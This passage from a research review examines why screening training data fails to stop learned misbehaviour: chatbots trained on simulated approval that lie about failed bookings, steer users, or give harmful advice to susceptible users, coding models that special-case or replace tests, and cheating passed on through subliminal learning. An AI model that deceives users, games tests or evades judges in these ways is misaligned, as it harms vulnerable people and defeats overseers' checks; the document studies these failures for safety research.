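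Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, this procedure also has the model learn from the worst conversations. In preliminary runs, Williams and colleagues used a form of expert iteration that fine-tuned the model on only the best conversations. They report similar results, but switched to KTO because progress with expert iteration was slower and less reliable. The finding that training for approval teaches harmful behaviour therefore probably carries over to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It is less certain that the veto results carry over, because those experiments used KTO.

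### Training with no check

The starting model behaved well in almost every conversation, except for some in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model recommended a small dose. In action advice, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an immunosuppressant was unlikely to matter.

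In the booking setting, the model learned three ways to avoid mentioning the error. It claimed that the booking had succeeded, raised doubts about whether the user should go at all, or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book. Lying brought approval because the simulated users rated the answer before they could find out that they had no booking.

### Harm aimed at a few susceptible users

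Most people who discuss an addiction with a chatbot would probably not reward it for encouraging the addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Susceptible users gave high ratings to answers that endorsed a harmful plan, and the others gave high ratings to appropriate advice. Notes at the start of each conversation described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

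Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful answers while treating everyone else appropriately. The researchers showed this with two versions of the notes about a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. Only his character traits differed. The model suggested that the independent owner explore the causes of his anger, but told the susceptible one to shout more often.

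In follow-up experiments in which half of the users were susceptible, the model also learned to tell the two groups apart by a cue unrelated to gullibility, when the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. When the opening messages gave no clue, it had to rely on the user's next reply and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

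Harmful answers are hard to find by sampling when the model gives them only to certain users. If 2% of users get them, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none. A plot of harm against approval that pooled all users would also hide the problem, because 98% of them rate harmful answers low.

### The four vetoes

GPT-4o-mini judged the conversations in four different ways:

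- **General prompt.** It decided whether the chatbot's answers were harmful, problematic and inappropriate, and the researchers discarded any conversation it flagged.
- **Constitution.** It applied a long list of written principles, which covered deception and manipulation along with subjects such as privacy, discrimination and medical advice.
- **Five-point scale.** It rated harm from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the ratings according to the probability it gave each one, and discarded conversations that averaged more than 2.
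- **Negative examples.** It used the general prompt, but the flagged conversations became disapproved examples, so training made such answers less probable.

None of the four was clearly the best. The five-point scale and the negative examples each had some advantage, but the advantages did not add up when the two were combined. Carroll (2024) described the effect in each setting in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk given shortly before the paper came out. The last column of the table comes from the paper, which also measured harm among the conversations that passed the veto.

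| Setting | Effect of the vetoes on the trained model | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Some reduction in harm | Much less harmful than the model's average |
| Booking | Small reduction, with steering in place of lying | Steering still common |
| Action advice | No drastic reduction | Harmful nudging still common |
| Politics | No drastic reduction | Much less harmful than the model's average |

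Judging by the table, the veto seems to have failed in two ways. In booking and action advice, the judge let through much of the harm. In therapy talk and politics, it caught most of it, but the model still learned the harmful behaviour. In those two settings, the judge would have been more useful for filtering the trained model's answers before users saw them, because it could recognise most of the harmful ones.

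### From lying to steering

When trained with a veto, the booking model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. When the ticket search failed, the model trained without a veto made up dates and a price of $50. The one trained with a veto agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning the error.

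The judge had enough information to catch this, because its input included the failed search and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The researchers had expected the veto to fail only if the judge's input left out the error. GPT-4o-mini evidently recognised a false statement more easily than a misleading omission in friendly advice.

The steering was one of the three behaviours that had already appeared without a veto. The veto excluded lies, the main alternative to steering, from the approved examples, and honest reports of the error got low ratings, so steering was one of the few ways left to score well. The earlier calculation with overt and subtle harm showed the same pattern.

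Williams and colleagues describe the subtler behaviour as something that would fool the judge, but behaviour can fool a judge without being intended to. When they had the model write out its reasoning before answering, one plan after veto training was to address the user's worries and suggest other dates or destinations, with the stated aim of being helpful and reassuring. Such reasoning doesn't reliably explain why a model acts as it does, but a monitor that searched it for plans to evade the veto would have found none in that example.

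By replacing lies with steering, the veto may have reduced the damage done by each bad answer, since a traveller who arrives at a hotel without a reservation has probably suffered more than someone who misses a film festival. But the traveller finds out and can complain, while the person who stayed at home may never know that the ticket search failed. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because each new detector removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive that produced it.

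### Whether borderline examples were enough

The results in therapy talk and politics are harder to explain, because the judge did remove most of the harmful conversations. The researchers attribute these results to the model learning from borderline conversations, which the judge classified as harmless but which leaned slightly towards what the user wanted to hear.

A model trained only on answers that the judge accepted could still produce many that the judge would veto. Suppose that answers vary in how strongly they encourage a bad plan, on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Users prefer more encouragement, and the judge vetoes everything above 2, which is 2.3% of answers. The next model trains on the top sixteenth of the accepted answers, which average 1.64. If its own answers centre on that average but vary as much as before, 36% of them exceed the limit. After further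 rounds, the share levels off at about 48%.

Borderline examples alone can therefore make vetoed behaviour much more common. But every training example in the calculation lies below the limit, so the new average does too, and if answers are spread symmetrically around that average, fewer than half can exceed the limit. In the experiment, however, the share of vetoed conversations rose during training and eventually reached almost 100% in therapy talk. Something else must have pushed the model past the limit, and there are at least three possible causes.

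One possible explanation, which the researchers suggest, is that a model trained on ratings that favor mildly encouraging answers over cautious ones may learn that more encouragement is better, and continue in that direction. A second, related explanation is that KTO also trains against disapproved examples. When users wanted encouragement, the cautious answers tended to get the lowest ratings, so KTO made them less probable. A veto on harmful conversations doesn't prevent harmless ones from being used as bad examples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't train against low-rated answers in this way, so the same veto might work better there.

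The third possibility is that some of the accepted conversations were clearly harmful, even though the accepted conversations were on average much less harmful than the full set. When nearly every conversation is harmful, even a judge with a low error rate lets through a few harmful ones, and these can make up much of what remains.

The experiment does not separate these explanations. Repeating it with expert iteration and the same veto would show how much the disapproved examples contributed, and labeling the accepted conversations by hand would show how many were borderline. The result is good evidence that a filter can work well on individual conversations and still fail to control what a model learns from them, but weaker evidence that borderline examples were enough on their own.

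### Mixing in safety data

Williams and colleagues also tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. They used HH-RLHF and a similar collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, and treated the preferred answers as approved examples and the others as disapproved ones. The safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, and neither collection worked much better than the other.

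A likely reason is that the two kinds of data did not conflict. A model can refuse the harmful requests in a general safety dataset and still encourage a susceptible user to gamble, because the prompts look different. The researchers did not test data that showed good answers to susceptible users in the same settings. Such data might have helped more, just as the choice of outside pictures mattered more than their number in Wei and colleagues' image experiment.

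### What standard benchmarks measured

The researchers then ran three public tests on the trained models. The first measures how much a user's suggestion changes the accuracy of answers to quiz questions. The second measures whether feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes more positive or negative when the user gives an opinion of it or claims to have written it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Unless the table shows otherwise, all users in training were susceptible.

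| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with HH-RLHF data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Two of the models trained entirely on susceptible users had noticeably higher scores for sycophancy in answers and for toxicity, so a careful developer might have investigated them. The model that had learned to lie about bookings scored exactly the same as the original, and the model that harmed only 2% of its users scored nearly the same. The safety data had not fixed the behaviour in therapy talk of the model trained with it. But that model had the best toxicity score in the table and better sycophancy scores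 than the original, so a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The tests missed the harm because they contained nothing resembling a susceptible user asking for support. The harm extended beyond the exact situations used in training. The models never saw the same starting point twice, and the harmful behaviour also appeared in related situations that the researchers had held back. It sometimes spread between settings too. For example, the model trained on action advice consistently lied about bookings. An evaluator needs conversations like those used in training to find the harm, and outsiders usually don't have them. Even with them, a model judge is likely to miss subtle cases of the kind that passed the veto.

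### Simulated users and older models

No real people took part in the experiment. The researchers point out that repeatedly deploying a model to collect feedback would be expensive and, with subjects such as addiction, ethically questionable. They accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, since risky actions always turn out to be enjoyable and the booking tool always fails. Because the tool always fails, an honest answer about a booking could hardly ever win approval. In normal use most bookings succeed, so honest answers would win plenty of approval and the pressure to lie would be weaker.

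Their main reply is that even if only 2% of real users reward harmful encouragement, the model can learn to treat them differently. This makes the result more plausible, but it still depends on the simulation. The simulated susceptible users rewarded encouragement consistently, and their notes or messages usually showed that they were susceptible. Real people rate few answers, and the same person may reward honesty one day and reassurance the next, so the signal would be noisier. But a large service would also have far more data to learn it from.

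Evidence from real products supports only the first half of the argument. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released almost six months after the paper, suggests that approval can teach a deployed model to flatter people. However, OpenAI's account of the update does not describe a veto on training examples.

The models are also old. The chatbot had 8 billion parameters, although the researchers also trained Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was small and inexpensive even in 2024. A current judge would probably notice that the film-festival answer concealed an error, so the booking result may be a poor guide to the best vetoes available now. But the researchers deliberately chose a judge more capable than the chatbot, and developers training a leading model may not have a judge more capable than that model. A better judge would also help less with therapy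 talk, where the vetoes already caught most of the harm.

GPT-4o-mini both vetoed training examples and scored the trained models for harm, which makes the results less certain. The exception was action advice, where harm was measured by how often simulated users took the harmful action. The scoring used more specific questions than the veto, such as whether the chatbot was nudging the user not to book, and this detected steering that the veto had missed. The results would still omit any kind of harm that GPT-4o-mini failed to recognise under both sets of instructions.

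### Later work

Later researchers have tried changing what the model is rewarded for as well as filtering its examples. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists two such approaches from 2025, one using rewards aimed specifically at deception and one using signals from a model's monitoring of itself. Such a reward could raise the score of an honest report that a booking had failed, which a veto cannot do. It would still have to count steering as deceptive, or the same substitution could happen again, as it did in the gradient-routing experiments with a weak monitor.

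Another option is to leave out feedback from susceptible users. An audience member at Carroll's talk asked whether a model could identify those users so that their conversations never entered training. Carroll replied that the traits that made a user vulnerable sometimes appeared in the trained model's written reasoning, so the information might already be available, but Carroll had not worked out how to use it. Such a filter would not help in the booking setting, where no user could see the error.

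## Why a correct check can leave the tendency in place

The judge in the veto experiments made mistakes, so false acceptances may explain some of the harm it failed to prevent. To test whether a check without mistakes would make training safe, researchers have removed every answer that met their definition of harm and trained on the rest. In some of these experiments, the harmful behaviour still became more common.

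### Honest programs written under a prompt to cheat

In 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alexander Turner gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed test cases was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so the model can pass it only by special-casing, which means writing the wrong output into the program for that input. The researchers counted this as reward hacking.

The researchers generated the answers under a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. In it, they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and said it would get no reward if it failed them. Under this prompt, 28% of the answers special-cased. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem, selected for honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples, each with written reasoning followed by an honest program. They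 then fine-tuned the model on these examples without that prompt, as if the answers had been given to a neutral request.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model special-cased significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the prompt that encouraged special-casing in the training examples, special-casing became less common, as one would expect from training on honest programs. The increase therefore depended on changing the prompt. The model learned to respond to a neutral request the way it had responded to an instruction to cheat.

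The reasoning traces in the training set show what the model may have learned. Half of them mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The trace discussed adding a condition to match that test but ended with the correct logic. The check covered only the program, so the example counted as honest, and the model learned to imitate the reasoning along with the program.

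### How reasoning can raise the rate of cheating

Suppose that the model's reasoning is either focused on passing the tests or not. With test-focused reasoning the model special-cases 45% of the time, and otherwise 2.5% of the time. The encouraging prompt produces test-focused reasoning in 60% of answers, which gives a hacking rate of 28%. The neutral prompt produces it in 10%, which gives a rate of 6.8%. After a perfect check removes every hack from the answers written under the encouraging prompt, the share with test-focused reasoning is

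$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.55}{0.60 \times 0.55 + 0.40 \times 0.975} = \frac{0.33}{0.72} \approx 46\%$$

If the model learns this test-focused reasoning under the neutral prompt, and the reasoning leads to cheating as often as before, its hacking rate rises from 6.8% to 22%. With the encouraging prompt kept, the same examples lower the share of test-focused reasoning from 60% to 46%, and the hacking rate falls from 28% to 22%. The calculation matches the direction of both results.

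Training on honest programs also counteracts the increase by teaching the model to write honest code after test-focused reasoning. To cancel the increase completely, the training would have to cut the chance that such reasoning ends in a hack from 45% to about 12%.

The effect also depends on how often the model hacked before training. A model that already reasons about the tests in most of its answers has little more of that reasoning to learn, so honest examples should make it hack less. Azarbal and colleagues saw this when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the neutral prompt. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates before training. Even so, every model hacked more after training with the neutral prompt than after training with the encouraging one.

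### Other explanations for the increase

Undetected hacks are an unlikely explanation for the increase. A language-model judge did most of the labelling, but Azarbal read many of the examples and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one and the labels needed no judge.

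The check may also have changed the mix of problems. If it removed the problems on which the model tends to cheat, the remaining answers might have come as close to cheating as their problems allowed. Drawing ten answers per problem limits this effect, because even if the model cheats in 80% of its answers to a problem, at least one of the ten will be honest 89% of the time.

A third explanation is that any text written under a prompt carries some of the prompt's influence. Developers already use this deliberately when they generate answers under a carefully written prompt, then train the model on those answers with the prompt removed, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were always there. This explanation makes the result less surprising, but it leaves open which part of the text carries the influence. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help answer that, but the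 original experiment did not include such a run.

Training on honest answers with the neutral prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. This sounds worse than it is, because the model trained on hacks still had the encouraging prompt in its examples and so was partly learning to cheat when told to. Training on hacks paired with the neutral prompt produced the most hacking.

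The experiment had only 146 training examples and one kind of task, and the researchers say this mechanism almost certainly isn't why leading models hack. The experiment is good evidence that a check on final answers can be correct and still not be enough, but weaker evidence of how often this happens when nobody has told the model to cheat.

### Attempts that did not count as hacks

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar failure with no written reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could get full reward for a wrong program by defining its own version of that function. An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the test function, passed its own version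 and contained a wrong program. The table gives the reward for programs that run.

| Tests | Program | Reward | Dropped as a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Correct | 3.5 | No |
| Left alone | Wrong | 0.5 | No |
| Replaced | Correct | 3.5 | No |
| Replaced | Wrong, passes its own tests | 3.5 | Yes |
| Replaced | Wrong, fails its own tests | 0.5 | No |

The researchers used ground-truth labels to drop every hack before each training update. Without any intervention, hacking took over in all ten runs. With the hacks dropped, the model still came to produce more hacks than correct answers in four of ten runs. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, but if the usual assumption were right, removing every hack should have prevented this in every run.

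In a run that the paper examines closely, the model had replaced the tests in most of the answers that remained after screening. Some of these answers contained correct programs, and others failed even their own tests. Wong and colleagues explain that, without a penalty, the model does not learn that replacing the tests is the bad behaviour.

The reward scheme may also encourage the model to replace the tests, even when hacks are dropped from training. Suppose that 10% of answers replace the tests with a version that always passes, and that 20% of programs are correct whether or not the tests are replaced. Dropping the hacks, which are the answers with replaced tests and incorrect programs, removes 8% of all answers. The other 2% that replaced the tests are all correct and earn 3.5, while answers that left the tests alone earn 1.1 on average. Reinforcement learning therefore makes replacing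 the tests more common. Failed attempts to replace the tests weaken this effect because they earn only 0.5. If every answer eventually replaced the tests, 80% would be hacks, even though no hack had ever contributed to an update.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning should avoid this distortion. If a developer drops the hacks and keeps only the high scorers, 2 of every 20 answers in the training set will have replaced the tests. That is 10%, the same share as before, so training leaves the habit as common as it was. If the trained model solved no more problems than before, 8% of its answers would still be hacks.

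### Dropping or penalising

Penalised answers stay in the calculation, so they count against the habit that produced them. Wong and colleagues' standard penalty of three points lowers a hack's reward to 0.5, the same as an ordinary wrong answer. In the example above, answers that replace the tests would then average 1.1, like the rest, so the habit would lose its advantage, and a larger penalty would put it at a disadvantage.

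The researchers had compared the two methods in an earlier version of the experiment, with three runs per method and half as many training steps. With ground-truth labels, the hack rate was about 0% when they penalised hacks and 0.9% when they dropped them, compared with 79% with no intervention. The small difference fits the later result, because attempts to replace the tests kept increasing when the researchers only dropped hacks.

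Wrong labels do more damage when training penalizes flagged answers than when it drops them. A penalty applies to the whole answer, so penalizing a good program by mistake discourages whatever was good about it, while dropping it only wastes the example. At equal label accuracy, dropping left the models' coding performance 2.3% higher on average. However, four runs with dropping exceeded a hacking rate of 20%, compared with one run with penalties.

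Developers who use rejection-sampling fine-tuning don't have this choice, since the method has no negative signal. They can only drop more answers or change what the model learns from those that remain.

### Screening more broadly

In the coding experiment, a broader check could reject any answer that replaces the tests, even if its program is correct. This would remove the behavior from the training set, but it would also discard correct programs. In the earlier version, 14% of the final answers from the model trained without intervention were correct and also tried to replace the tests.

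Wong and colleagues tested broader screening on medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis. The reward gave half marks for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, and the model became sycophantic. Their first detector, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, caught 18% of sycophantic answers in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 10% of the non-sycophantic ones. Penalising the answers it flagged did not reduce sycophancy.

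They then lowered the detector's threshold so that it caught 75% and wrongly flagged 48%, dropped the flagged answers instead of penalising them, and used easier training questions. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a detector, to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Broader screening accounts for only part of these results, because the other two changes also contributed. It also requires more computing, because a developer who discards 48% of the harmless answers has to generate nearly twice as many to fill the same training set.

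The approach worked much less well on short biographies, where the model invented facts that made its answers seem more detailed. A similar combination reduced invention by only 9 points, and dropping answers worked slightly less well there than penalising them. Penalties from a more capable language-model judge, with a lower threshold and easier prompts, cut invention by 86.2 points. On the medical questions, they cut sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. Broader screening helps only if the detector recognises the behaviour as it appears during training.

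### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A check of the reasoning could catch every attempt to cheat and still miss a trait that leaves no visible mark in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for instance, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student often then names the cat as its favourite animal.

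The effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number sequences with the most restrictive form of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and it named the cat 87% of the time. When they adjusted all the model's parameters instead, it did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, they found that adjusting all the parameters also passed on the preference strongly, although *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that the effect comes from LoRA. Some failures to reproduce subliminal learning may therefore reflect too little data or unsuitable settings.

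A tendency to cheat can pass between models in the same way as a harmless love of cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of a Qwen model so that it cheated at computer chess, then had it generate 100,000 number sequences. Student models trained on these numbers cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from unaltered or randomly altered teacher models cheated in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers did not by itself cause the cheating.

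These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain far more information than the text. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses only the text. In another experiment, the researchers passed on a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. Transfer through text alone worked but was weaker and took 50 times as many examples, so it is uncertain whether the tendency to cheat would have survived with 100,000 examples of plain text.

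Some traits do pass through ordinary amounts of text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then removed anything about counting or spelling from its answers to everyday instructions. A student model trained on 11,000 of these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed through faithful paraphrases despite strict filtering, though the effect was strong for only two of five animals.

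### When the models must share a base

Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning required the teacher and student to come from the same base model. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with letter counting. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

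*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a direction that is partly specific to that model. A student from the same base model predicts the teacher's numbers better if it makes the same shift, so training favours the shift. A student with a different internal structure benefits less from it.

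The requirement is not absolute. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Transfer was stronger in a related experiment called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answered ordinary instructions and a judge removed answers that hinted at the teacher's preference. But the remaining answers still contained faint traces of the preference that people and language models could often detect. Missing those traces was an error in the check, whereas no reader could find the signal in the numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also reports transfer between models with different starting parameters when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities.

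In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model that writes the answers usually shares a base with the model trained on them. This does no harm if they are the same model with the same prompt, because there is no additional trait to pass on. But if the answers come from a specialist or a later checkpoint that has learned to cheat, even its honest answers might pass on some of that tendency.

Subliminal learning alone can't explain Azarbal and colleagues' results. The other models also hacked more after training on GPT-4o-mini's answers with the neutral prompt than with the encouraging one, and the reasoning often mentioned the tests openly. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may still have contributed.

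### Selecting with a biased scorer

The model that scores the answers can pass on a trait even if it writes none of them. Feng and colleagues studied a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing set of answer pairs. For each prompt *p*, with a preferred answer *r⁺* and a rejected answer *r⁻*, the teacher calculates

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p,s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

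where π is the probability that the teacher gives an answer and *s* is an instruction such as to love owls. A high *w* means that the instruction makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers kept the pairs with the highest values and trained a student on them. In many cases the student acquired the preference, although the teacher had only selected from existing text.

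A reward model with a hidden preference could have a similar effect when it picks the best of a model's own answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, a student trained only on its own outputs picked up a judge's hidden trait through the scores. Removing the differences between the judges' rewards stopped the transfer. Nobody has shown the same for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps less information from the scores. If it does happen there, checking each selected answer for harm would not reveal the bias.

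### Checking reasoning and sources

A developer can extend the safety check to the reasoning and reject examples in which the model considers cheating. In Azarbal and colleagues' data, rejecting every trace in which the model stated an intention to pass the tests would remove about 47 of the 146 examples. Many of these were probably innocent, since programmers normally want their code to pass tests. Azarbal picked ten traces at random and found two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven that looked innocent. With ten candidates per problem, a developer could often choose an honest answer with innocent reasoning instead of dropping the problem. Azarbal and colleagues didn't test whether checking the reasoning would prevent the increase in hacking.

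Developers have to check for subliminal traits by tracing where the answers came from, because reading the answers won't reveal them. They can record which model and prompt produced each answer and which model scored it, then test those models for the tendency. They can also have a model with a different base write the answers, but they then lose the convenience of training a model on its own output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for detecting and blocking subliminal transfer without harming task performance, but its experiments cover only animal preferences.

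Removing harmful answers is sometimes enough, as when Khalifa and colleagues filtered the cheating solutions out of o4-mini's output. But their conditions were much more favourable than those in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, because nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, it had rarely done so, and the students trained on its solutions came from different base models.

### Changing the prompt in training

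If pairing answers with a more innocent prompt makes cheating more common, pairing them with a more permissive one might make it rarer. Azarbal and colleagues later proposed this remedy, called recontextualization. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on them as if the prompt had allowed it. Given the earlier figures, only 6% of honest answers written under the neutral prompt would contain test-focused reasoning. Training on them under the encouraging prompt could cut the hacking rate under that prompt from 28% to about 5%.

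Inoculation prompting also adds a permissive instruction during training, but leaves the misbehaviour in the data. The model is meant to learn to misbehave when the instruction is present and behave normally once the developer removes it. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to their training prompt saying that the test would pass. Two Qwen models then cheated almost every time during training, but hardly ever when the researchers removed the sentence. But a model that cheats on nearly every problem gets little practice at solving them honestly.

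The method was less reliable in the earlier version of Wong and colleagues' coding experiment. Some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost complete hacking, and the prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most. The prompt may also have to describe the exploit, which a developer can't do until someone has found it. Jose and Stastny's prompts, for example, described specific exploits such as ending the program before any test could fail.

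Inoculation can also hide a problem from ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful data with inoculation prompts. The models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when a system prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even when the system prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when a model trained on its own answers, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

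Diluting harmful examples with good ones had a similar effect. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a coding format. A developer who uses either method therefore needs to test the model with prompts that resemble its training data, including the instructions removed after training.
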